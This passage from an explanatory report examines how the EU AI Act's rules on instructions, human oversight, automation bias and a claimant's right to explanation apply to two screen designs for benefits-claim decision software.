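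The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including systems with the uses listed in its Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions access to essential services among those uses, which probably covers the benefits software. Articles 13 and 14, on information and human oversight, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

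The office may have even longer if it already uses the software. Systems in use before the new date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires suppliers to provide instructions that cover a system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and help users interpret the output. A conflict between the two components is arguably a circumstance that affects accuracy, since each is less reliable when they disagree. If so, the supplier should report accuracy in conflict cases as well as overall. The second display shows the officer much of this information. But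 Article 13 requires only that the office receive it, so a supplier could perhaps explain 0.82 in a manual and keep the first display.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The first display has an "allow" button, so officers can override the recommendation, and a training course could make them aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention preselected answers or the order of information, but it does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", including through suitable interface tools, and a preselected refusal is hard to reconcile with that.

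Much will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The first display could pass a checklist that covers only whether officers can override the system. The swap test would be a fairly cheap experiment, but the supplier and the office would have to cooperate, because the supplier controls the screen and the office has the officers and the claims. The Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between them, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out, and makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias.

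Article 86 gives a claimant whom a decision significantly harms the right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The article is outside the postponed sections, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a claimant could rely on it before then.

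BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. With the first display, the office may be able to report only that an officer confirmed a recommended refusal. With the second, it has the officer's provisional view, the information the officer then saw, and the final reasons. That sequence doesn't prove what changed the officer's mind, and officers who expect claimants to read their first thoughts may write them more cautiously. But suppose the record shows that the officer first leaned towards allowing the claim, then refused it because the claimant had spent 20 of the 41 days out of hospital. The claimant could contest that reason on appeal, perhaps with a doctor's letter showing that the illness continued after the hospital stay.
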